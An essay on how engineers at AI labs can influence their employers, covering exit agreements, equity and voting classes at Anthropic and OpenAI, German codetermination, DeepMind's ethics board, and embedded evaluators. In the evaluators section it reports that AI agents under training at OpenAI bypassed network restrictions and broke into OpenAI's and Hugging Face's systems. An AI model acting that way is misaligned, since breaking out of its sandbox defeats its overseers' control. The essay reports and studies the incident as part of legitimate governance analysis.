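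American labour law protects employees who speak out together about their working conditions, but it gives less protection to criticism of the product. In 1949 technicians in a contract dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning the dispute, and the station fired them. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that it could, because they had disparaged the company's product without connecting their criticism to their employment. Engineers who condemn a military contract purely because of what it does to other people are in a similar position.

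This gap exists because whistleblower laws enlist employees to help enforce rules or prevent serious harm, and lawmakers have decided to permit many military uses of AI. If every moral objection justified a leak, one employee could expose the secrets of any customer she disapproved of. That risk is a reason to require confidentiality, but it doesn't justify lifetime bans on criticism. Lawmakers could forbid those bans without protecting leaks, which would have let Liguori explain why she resigned without fearing a lawsuit over her opinions.

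### Holding OpenAI to its founding promise

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court to accept their amicus brief in a lawsuit over control of the company. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a competitor, had sued to stop a planned restructuring that would end the nonprofit parent's control of the business. At least four of the former employees, including Kokotajlo, had signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Under the old exit agreements, signing the brief could have cost them their vested units.

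They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. They had also worked inside the company, and according to their brief, its leaders had repeatedly told staff that the structure mattered and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. If so, the promise of nonprofit control was part of what OpenAI offered employees in return for their work, and the company was proposing to withdraw it after they had done that work.

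The employees had no right to enforce the promise themselves, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had power over the restructuring. Less than a month after the former employees filed the brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after talks with both attorneys general and after hearing from civic leaders. The officials were already investigating, and other campaigners had been pressing them, so the brief was probably only a small part of the pressure on OpenAI. But the former employees could testify to what OpenAI had told its staff, which few other critics could do.

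## Shares, and why they rarely carry control

The former OpenAI employees who defended its nonprofit control had received part of their pay as claims on its profits, but those claims gave them no vote on the restructuring. Most frontier labs pay engineers partly in equity, so many engineers own part of a company whose decisions they can't influence.

A share can carry economic rights, voting rights or both. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of any dividend and part of the price if someone buys the company. Voting rights let the holder vote on who becomes a director and on a few other matters, such as mergers.

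Even voting rights don't let shareholders run the business. Delaware law gives that job to the directors, so a majority of shareholders can't order a company to cancel a military contract. They can replace directors who refuse, but only if their shares let them elect those directors.

### How companies pay staff in equity

A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If an engineer has options on 1,000 shares at $10 and the price rises to $83, she can make $73,000. But she has no vote until she pays $10,000 for the shares, and some start-ups make staff who buy shares sign their votes over to the chief executive.

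Restricted stock consists of shares that the company can take back if the employee leaves too soon. The employee can usually vote them from the start. Large technology companies more often grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares on set dates and carry no vote until then.

The shares may carry no vote even after the company delivers them. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no vote. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes in 2025 through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. An engineer at Google DeepMind could therefore earn $10m of Alphabet stock without gaining a vote on who its directors are.

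| What the employee receives | What it is | Say in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Stock options | A right to buy shares at a fixed price | None until she buys them |
| Restricted stock | Shares she may lose if she leaves early | Usually an ordinary vote |
| Restricted stock units | A promise of shares on set dates | None until the shares arrive, and none then if they are voteless |
| OpenAI's former profit units | A claim on future profits | None |

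OpenAI moved away from profit units when it restructured. In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that it was adopting "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The change made employees' equity easier to understand, but the OpenAI Foundation still appoints every director.

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges for investors to buy them. Managers decide when to hold such a sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Sellers receive cash but gain no say in how the company is run, and any votes attached to their shares pass to the buyers.

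Shares can also give managers leverage over employees. OpenAI's exit papers, for example, let the company exclude former employees from share sales. In 2023, though, a planned share sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to rebel against the board. Managers lose most of this leverage when a company goes public, because employees can then sell their shares to anyone, usually after waiting several months.

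### Anthropic's five classes of share

On 20 November 2026 Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's five classes of stock on its cover.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | Yes | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
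| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | No | Elects most of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on "certain limited matters" |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote, and the trust elects the other four. The existing trustees choose new trustees.

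The founders' voting power far exceeds their economic stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's charitable fund has 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together must own roughly 10%. Class F raises their portion of the general vote to more than half, and Anthropic can't dilute that voting power by issuing more stock. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of share.

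*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the researchers Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah among the seven people who control Class F. They have this power as founders, and later recruits can't earn it. Even early staff may not have it. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

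Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic either, though Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%. Anthropic's suppliers do have contracts that set the conditions for lending it money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Engineers might also get more from a contract than from votes, since a clause letting an engineer refuse military work would protect her even if she owned no shares.

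### What 10% of Class A is worth in a vote

Suppose Anthropic's staff, excluding the founders, own 10% of Class A and all vote the same way. They would have 4.99% of the general vote (10% of 49.9%). Even if every other Class A holder joined them, they would have 49.9% and would lose if all the Class F holders voted against them.

The result could be different if the founders disagreed. If most of them can't agree on how to vote Class F, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The staff's 10% of Class A then counts for 10% of the whole vote, twice as much as before.

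Shareholders might vote on a resolution to request a report on military sales. If staff vote their 10% of Class A shares in favour and the other 90% splits evenly, 55% of Class A supports it.

| How the founders vote Class F | How Class A divides | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 55% in favour | 27.4% | Fails |
| Against | 100% in favour | 49.9% | Fails |
| They can't agree | 55% in favour, including staff | 55% | Passes |
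| They can't agree | 45% in favour, with staff against | 45% | Fails |

Staff shares therefore matter most when the founders are divided. To divide them, staff would have to win over enough founders to prevent a majority against the resolution. An engineer who can change a founder's mind may affect the vote more than all her colleagues' shares do.

Class F disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group for 90 days. Class A would then have the whole general vote, but the trust would still elect most of the board.

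### Class E and the trust

Class E is the only class reserved for employees. It excludes the co-founders, and holders lose it if they go to work for a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The last rule is reasonable, since Anthropic wouldn't want a competitor's staff voting on its affairs, but it means that an engineer who carries out a threat to join a competitor gives up her vote.

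Accounts of what Class E holders can decide vary. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that Class E holders would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes them as voting on "specified protections". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

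A shareholder override would fit Anthropic's 2023 statement that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter shortly before the flotation. The charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock, but loops presumed that the separate trust agreement gave shareholders a way to dissolve the trust.

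Staff might take part in such an override through Class E, but the phrase "certain limited matters" on the prospectus cover doesn't establish that. Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed.

If he is right and an override needs both groups, employees could stop the founders from overruling the trust. That would give engineers a real governance right, which is unusual, but it would not let them overrule the founders or propose their own safety policy. Employees might also side with the founders against the trust, especially if the trustees wanted to slow the company down and staff owned a lot of Class A stock.

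### Votes at OpenAI

Nothing in OpenAI's published description of its structure resembles Class E, so its staff appear to have even less formal say than Anthropic's.

The two labs also differ in what their overseers stand to gain. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, while AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at roughly $220 billion. The Foundation can spend that money on charity, but it has a reason to care about the share price when it decides whether to stop a release.

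Even formal control may not settle a dispute. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, staff without votes prevailed over the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) cites this in *As Anthropic Goes Public* as a reason to ask who can really say no at an AI company.

### Shares that let employees sue

Shares can also give engineers a right to sue. Shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI Group who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public interest. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2m are enough.

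At the offer price, $2m of Anthropic stock is 24,097 shares. Some engineers probably own that many, and others could pool their holdings. At OpenAI, which was still private in mid-2026, engineers would have needed 2% of the company, or about $17 billion of shares at the $852 billion valuation investors gave it that March.

Winning would be much harder than filing the case. The directors meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved. A court would be unlikely to cancel a military contract merely because the plaintiffs thought it was immoral. Still, a credible lawsuit could make directors consider an objection more carefully and record their reasons.

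### The Amazon climate resolution

In 2018, more than a dozen current and former Amazon employees who owned stock used a cheaper shareholder right, proposing a resolution for the following year's annual meeting. They asked the board to report on how Amazon would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and cope with disruption from climate change. American rules then let anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year propose a resolution, though regulators have since tightened this requirement for newer shareholders.

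The employees didn't need their managers' permission, but the rules limited what they could ask for. A company can usually exclude a resolution that interferes with its ordinary business, such as its choice of customers. Resolutions on social issues are also normally advisory, so the board can ignore one that passes. That's why activists often ask for a report instead of a ban.

More than 8,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter supporting the climate resolution. The resolution failed in May 2019 with about 30% of the vote. Jeff Bezos, the founder and chief executive, controlled about 16% of the shares, so unlike Anthropic's founders, he didn't have a majority. The employees could have won by persuading enough other investors.

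In September Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. More than 1,000 employees had planned to walk out over the climate the next day, so the resolution was only one part of the pressure. Amazon kept selling cloud services to oil companies, though the employees had wanted it to stop.

Owning shares let the campaign's leaders put a question to investors but didn't protect their jobs. In April 2020 Amazon fired two of them, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had also begun supporting warehouse workers during the pandemic. The company said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board found the dismissals illegal, and in 2021 Amazon agreed to pay the women lost wages.

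An Anthropic engineer could propose a similar resolution once she met the ownership rules. The founders could defeat it by voting together, but if the Class A vote showed that most outside investors supported it, managers would learn that the objection went well beyond their own staff.

### A stake in good governance or in growth

Some people argue that equity gives engineers a reason to care how a company is run, since a serious accident, lawsuit or ban could wipe out much of their wealth. Because shares often vest over several years, engineers also have a reason to oppose a decision that raises this year's revenue but endangers the company later. They may also spot such a danger before outside investors do.

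Equity rewards growth, including growth that harms other people. If a company's model helps a government spy on its citizens, the citizens suffer, but the company's share price may rise. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company causes. Equity therefore encourages good governance only to the extent that bad governance costs the company money.

This conflict is more serious for some decisions than for others. Suppose an engineer has $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the offer price, and a new military contract would add $200 million to the company's annual profit. If investors value the company at 30 times its profit, the contract would add $6 billion, or about 0.43%, to its value. Her shares would gain about $21,000, which is unlikely to change her mind about working on weapons.

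Now suppose she is deciding whether to support a long pause in training more powerful models, which would halve the share price and cost her $2.5m. Equity is therefore a fairly small conflict of interest in most disputes about a single customer, but a very large one in a dispute about whether the company should slow down.

Stock options can make risk more attractive to engineers who hold them. Suppose an engineer can buy shares at $80 when they trade at $83. Using the option now would make her $3 a share. A risky release has an even chance of raising the price to $123 or cutting it to $43. An ordinary shareholder would break even on average, but the engineer would make $43 a share if the release succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $21.50. She may therefore want the company to take the gamble.

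Equity doesn't always stop people from speaking out. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, senior researchers who probably owned valuable Anthropic stock, publicly backed parts of Jacob Coxon's warning about the company just before its IPO. But their example doesn't show how many others kept quiet. Anthropic evidently thinks the conflict of interest is real, since its interviewers have asked candidates about it.

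### What happens when employees give shares away

Giving away shares reduces an engineer's personal stake in growth. If she donates 80% of her $5m in shares, a pause that halves the share price costs her $500,000 instead of $2.5m. The donation also reduces what she would lose from an accident or scandal, so it weakens her financial incentive to prevent one.

She may still care about the money she has promised to charity. If she thinks it will save lives, the pause could seem just as costly as before, and perhaps harder to justify, because the poor would now bear most of the loss. If her employer matches her gift dollar for dollar, that doubles the loss. Charities would receive $8m from her $4m gift at the current price, but only $4m if the price halves before she donates. Rijo notes that the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus include one on matching donations.

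All seven of Anthropic's controlling founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, each would still have nearly $4 billion. They would also keep their votes, because Class F doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the company.

An employee who donates Class A shares normally gives up the votes attached to them, but the charity may not get to use those votes. Rijo found two agreements among the exhibits that irrevocably give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes on shares belonging to two charities. If the same terms applied to shares donated by staff, the donations would increase Amodei's voting power. The charities would keep the economic rights, so they would benefit financially from Anthropic's growth. Any that fund or carry out AI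 safety research would then have a conflict of interest of their own.

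## Employee seats on boards and independent oversight bodies

Engineers who own shares can vote as investors if those shares carry voting rights. In Germany and several other European countries, employees elect some of a company's directors whether or not they own shares. Codetermination combines this board representation with works councils, which are elected staff bodies that share decisions about daily working life.

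### Employee directors in Germany

A large German company has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which includes the employee directors. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them. At many companies, it must also approve investments above a certain size.

Jäger and Schoefer explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026) that employees get a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 staff and half in larger ones. But half the seats is only near-parity, because the shareholders' side can win a tied vote. Under the Codetermination Act, *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* (1976), the supervisory board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair. If nobody gets one, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the deputy. When a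 vote ties, the board votes again, and if it ties a second time, the chair gets a second vote, which the deputy never has.

On a near-parity board of 12, the six employee representatives can win a vote if one shareholder representative joins them or abstains. On a one-third board of the same size, the four employee representatives need votes from three of the other eight members.

The employee side may not be united either. On a near-parity board of 12, two of the six employee seats go to trade union representatives and one to a senior manager. Engineers would have to compete with the company's other employees for the remaining three.

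An AI lab might also be exempt, because the Act excludes companies that directly and mainly serve scientific purposes. A pure research lab might qualify, but a lab that sells subscriptions to millions of people would struggle to. The Act also covers only companies with a German legal form. If Google's German subsidiary were large enough, its staff could elect directors of the subsidiary, but not of Alphabet.

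A separate 1960 law gives Volkswagen's employees a stronger position by requiring two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory. On a board of 20, that means 14 votes, so the ten shareholder representatives need at least four votes from the employee side. A law that applied the same rule to military contracts would let seven of the ten employee representatives block one.

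### Works councils and new technology

Staff can elect a works council in any German workplace with at least five employees, and about 40% of German workers have one. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. They resemble the lower rungs of the ladder of rights, with one much stronger power:

- The employer must tell the works council about plans to use AI in working procedures.
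- It must consult the council about how the plans will affect employees, early enough for the council's objections to make a difference.
- It needs the council's agreement, or a ruling in place of it, to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that Germany's Federal Labour Court applies the right over monitoring to any equipment that can be used for monitoring, whatever its purpose. This could include much ordinary software that records what its users do.

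If the two sides can't agree on a monitoring system, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a court appoints an independent chair if the sides can't agree on one. The chair doesn't vote at first. If the members tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the next vote. The employer pays for the committee, and its decision binds both sides.

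A works council can also go to court to stop an employer from introducing a monitoring tool without its agreement, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington. Germany's governing parties want to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, so some of these rights may soon change.

Works councils have much less say over technology that the company sells. Suppose a lab builds an AI system that reads people's messages and flags those who seem disloyal. Its works council could delay the system's use on the lab's own engineers but couldn't stop the lab from selling it to a government to use on citizens.

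A German works council may propose changes to the company's production and investment plans to protect jobs. The employer must discuss the proposals, and in a workplace with more than 100 employees it must give written reasons for rejecting them. The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace had no such right, and managers refused to negotiate over the stewards' plan for new products. But a German employer can still reject the council's proposals, and the council may not call a strike.

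### What employee directors change

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermination would ruin companies. Once investors had paid for a factory, employees could use their power on the board to take the returns as higher wages. Investors would expect this "hold-up" and refuse to pay for the factory, leaving everyone poorer.

Simply comparing companies with and without employee directors can't test the prediction, because those with them are usually larger and differ in other ways. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a German reform as a better test. Until August 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then abolished the requirement for corporations with up to 500 employees that registered on or after 10 August, but kept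 it for existing ones. Small companies that registered a day apart could therefore face different rules.

The researchers compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after it. To account for other differences between older and younger companies, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. Politicians had agreed on the cut-off only that May, so founders had little time to avoid it, and the researchers found no sign that they had tried.

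Companies with employee directors paid wages 0.4% to 2.3% higher, depending on the method, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The main estimates ruled out a wage increase of more than 4%. Investment did not fall, contrary to Jensen and Meckling's prediction. Companies with employee directors had more fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, and produced 2% to 8% more value per worker. They survived about as long as companies without employee directors, with roughly half of each group still in business after 20 years.

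Fewer than a tenth of the corporations had more than 500 employees, so the results may not apply to near-parity boards or to companies as large as Google.

Finland gave employees a weaker right in 1991. In companies with at least 150 staff, they could ask for representation and negotiate its form with managers, and most often the two sides set up an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, employees could fill 20% of the seats on a board or management group, and the company chose which. These representatives had no say in choosing or paying managers, setting wages or handling strikes.

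Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the 150-employee threshold, before and after the law.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the Finnish law |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | About 7% higher, though the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 14% |
| Workers leaving for unemployment or other non-employment | 2 percentage points lower, a fall of about 14% |
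| Pay, after allowing for who worked there | 1.6% higher, on the edge of statistical significance |
| Workers moving to another employer | No clear change |

The last result fits poorly with Hirschman's theory, which predicts that people with a voice are less likely to leave. The law took effect during a deep recession, when talking to employees may have helped managers find alternatives to lay-offs. Its effect on jobs might be smaller in a stronger economy.

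Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed research from several countries and found that codetermination had no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. They suggest the effects are small because the laws give workers little authority, many European employers already listen to staff informally, and unions and labour law already deal with many of the same problems. One study they cite found that workers at German companies with near-parity boards were better protected from lay-offs but earned slightly less.

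A few board seats for employees are therefore unlikely to ruin a company or to shift much power to its engineers.

### Do employee directors influence products?

The German and Finnish studies measure outcomes such as wages, investment, jobs and company survival, but not whether employee directors influenced what a company sold or who bought it. A company could drop an arms customer because its employee directors objected, and these measures might not change. The lack of a large economic effect therefore doesn't show whether board seats would help engineers who object to a contract.

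Other evidence suggests that employee directors have modest influence. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that they don't substantially change high-level decisions, because they usually hold a minority of seats. But German supervisory boards reportedly make most decisions unanimously. This could be because employee directors give way on major questions or because executives drop plans they expect those directors to oppose, and the votes alone can't show which is more common.

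A board seat is also of little use to a director who doesn't know what is happening. In 2015 American regulators exposed software that Volkswagen had installed in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide to cheat emissions tests. Some of the company's engineers had known about it for years. Employees' representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board, but the board didn't stop the fraud. Engineers need a safe way to reach their directors as well as the right to elect them.

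### The employee director Google refused

The organisers of the 2018 Google walkout demanded an employee representative on the company's board, and Google refused. At Alphabet's 2019 annual meeting, shareholders then voted down a proposal to nominate an employee director. The proposal could not have passed without the founders' votes.

Most Google employees learned about Project Dragonfly and the payment to Andy Rubin from journalists. An employee director might have heard about them earlier, but would have had to keep the board's business confidential, and so could not have told colleagues or organised a petition.

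No American law requires companies to have employee directors. Two 2018 Senate bills would have let staff at large companies elect some of the directors, a third under one bill and 40% under the other, but neither passed. On a board of seven, like Anthropic's, 40% would mean three seats. Companies can add such seats voluntarily, but setting up a German-style works council is legally risky. American labour law forbids employers to dominate or finance a body that negotiates with them on behalf of staff, a rule originally aimed at fake unions.

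### DeepMind's ethics board and bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they tried to control the use of their technology through the sale contract. Lovely, drawing on a book by the journalist Cade Metz, writes that they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee their technology.

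In 2014, Google accepted the conditions that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence the company built. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The ethics board met only once, in 2015. Its members included the philosopher Toby Ord, but also Larry Page, who had co-founded Google and could hardly be independent of it. The board's promised authority also depended on a technology that didn't yet exist and that experts still define differently, so Google could have argued for years that it was too early for oversight.

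The military ban was clearer, but DeepMind's engineers probably couldn't have enforced it. It was part of a deal between Google and DeepMind's sellers, who could presumably agree to drop it. Demis Hassabis, one of the sellers, helped announce the end of Google's own weapons pledge in 2025. The full terms of the sale have never become public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone formally cancelled the ban or Google just stopped observing it.

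DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, which led to years of negotiation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

The DeepMind founders' fallback had become much worse since they sold the company to Google in 2014. Before the sale, they could have taken it to Facebook. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind's technology and paid for its computers, so they could no longer threaten to take DeepMind elsewhere. They could still have hurt Google by resigning, which helps explain why it raised their pay.

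DeepMind also tried outside scrutiny on a smaller scale in 2016, when it appointed nine unpaid reviewers to examine its health care work and publish their findings. The panel closed after Google announced in 2018 that it was taking over the health team.

### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. Google chose the members and could ignore their advice. The council was supposed to meet four times that year.

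More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, after nine days.

Google had wanted a range of political opinion on the council, a reasonable aim for a body that considers the public interest. But it had given employees no part in choosing the members, so they could influence the choice only by protesting after the announcement. Their protest removed a member they opposed, but it also ended the council.

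DeepMind's union organisers now want an independent ethics body. Google could nominally meet that demand by appointing another council, ignoring its advice and keeping the power to close it within days.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators to examine its work, with permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

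Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome this access but point out that evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop". In reply to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, they say the arrangement lacks three things that make bank supervision work. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

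One proposal would turn evaluators into supervisors. Participating labs would pay into a fund managed by an independent body, so no lab would pay its own supervisors directly. A supervisor would first take a concern to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could also stop a lab from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment.

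| Who oversees the company | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee director in Germany | Employees elect them | The company | Board papers, which they must keep confidential | Nothing alone; they need a majority of the board |
| Outside trust, as at Anthropic | Existing trustees | Trustees have no financial stake in the company | Mostly what the company tells them | Nothing directly, but they elect most of the directors |
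| Embedded evaluator | The lab | Possibly the lab; Anthropic's plan doesn't guarantee independent funding | As much as an employee sees, if the labs keep their promises | Nothing; they can warn and publish |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Someone other than the lab | A fund shared by the labs | As much as an employee sees | Certain training runs, releases and uses of agents |

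Access is less useful if the people who have it don't understand what they see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside evaluators might have been just as slow, but checking such signs would have been their main job.

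Oversight bodies can also fail to use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure not to halt a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A lab that accepted a supervisor while its rivals didn't could fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the supervisor's power to stop training and releases should begin only after a set number of labs have signed up, like a resignation pledge that takes effect once enough colleagues have joined. They acknowledge that a lab could later withdraw from a contract, so lasting supervision would need a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea.

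Their proposal would do more for an engineer who fears an unsafe model than for one who objects to a customer. The supervisor could block a dangerous release but would have no special power over a lawful military contract for a model already on sale. An employee director could argue and vote against that contract if it came before the board. If the contract was classified, the director might need a security clearance to find out what it was for.

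## Whether engineers should hold these rights

Employee directors, rights of refusal and union contracts all reduce managers' control over some decisions. People who want engineers to have such rights usually give one of three reasons: engineers know about dangers that others don't, they share responsibility for what they build, or the need for their cooperation limits what powerful people can do with it. These reasons support different rights, so a good argument against a veto may not apply to a right to refuse work.

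### The argument from knowledge

1. Engineers often learn about a technology's dangers before regulators, lawmakers or the public.
2. People make better decisions about a technology if they know its dangers.
3. Engineers will share more of what they know if they can speak without punishment and managers have to listen.
4. Engineers should therefore have rights to be informed, to be consulted and to give warnings.

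The Franck Report of June 1945 relied on an early version of this argument. The scientists who wrote it felt a duty to advise the American government because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that almost nobody else knew about. They recommended demonstrating the bomb before any attack on Japan and suggested ways to control nuclear weapons internationally. But they did not claim authority on policy, and left the decision to the country's political and military leaders.

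Other writers go further. In her IPS Journal essay, also published as *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026), the law professor Kate Andrias concludes that workers must have a say in whom AI serves and how customers use it. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes a second chamber, representing the company's workers, alongside the board that represents its investors. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. Ferreras thinks outside regulators can't do this job because developers keep revising what a model is for and know about each change long before a regulator does. A car, by contrast, has a settled use and a short list of possible safety features.

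Ferreras's case for a veto depends more on distrust of investors than on what engineers know. Knowledge alone doesn't justify letting staff overrule managers who have already heard them, so she must also claim that directors who answer only to investors will put profit ahead of a warning. The chamber she proposes would represent the whole workforce, so sales staff could help outvote the engineers who had spotted a danger.

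Managers can ignore detailed advice. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Turner says Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nobody took it up before Google signed. He admits that readers can't check his account of private conversations. If his account is accurate, a right to be consulted would have obliged Google to consider the proposal, though not to adopt it.

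Critics of the stronger conclusions reply that technical skill is not moral or political skill. In 1945 Compton, Lawrence and the two other physicists on the government's scientific panel wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Yet they had just made a political and military judgement by advising that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

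Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the same objection about software in a 2020 letter quoted by Quartz. He wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about building software, but "do not know more about how society should be organized". He is right, but chief executives don't know more about this either, and they now make many of these decisions. His objection supports leaving the decisions to public bodies, but gives no reason to prefer managers to engineers.

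Engineers often mix the two kinds of judgement. In the court brief supporting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees argued in a single sentence, quoted by Newswav, that the best current AI can't reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and that nobody should be able to use it for mass surveillance of Americans. The signatories can speak as experts on the first claim, but they have the same standing as any other citizen on the second.

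Sam Altman described a similar division to OpenAI's staff in March 2026. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but didn't want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) cites a transcript in which he said "You don't get to weigh in on that" about strikes on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela.

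The division is harder to keep in practice. Suppose tests show that a targeting model mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a military one. The error rate is a technical finding, but an engineer can hardly call the model "ready" or "unsafe" without judging how many mistakes are acceptable. She can at least report the error rate separately from her opinion of it.

Engineers' shareholdings cast doubt on premise 3, because someone whose wealth depends on her employer's share price has a reason to play down a danger even if she is free to speak. Brookings argues that staff have less incentive than executives to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences, but concedes that the distinction between worker and owner is blurred at AI labs. It also calls these employees "both society's first line of defense and its last". Because many of them own shares in their employers, society would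 be unwise to rely on them alone.

### The argument from responsibility

1. Someone who knowingly helps to do serious harm shares responsibility for it.
2. An engineer who builds or adapts a technology for a harmful use helps to do that harm.
3. Employers shouldn't punish people for declining to take part in what they sincerely believe is serious harm.
4. An engineer should therefore be able to decline such work and keep her job.

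Leo Szilard appealed to the first two premises when he asked colleagues to sign his petition against using the atomic bomb. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he pointed out that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, although protesters there had risked prison or death. The American scientists risked only the displeasure of their project's leaders, so they had less excuse for keeping quiet.

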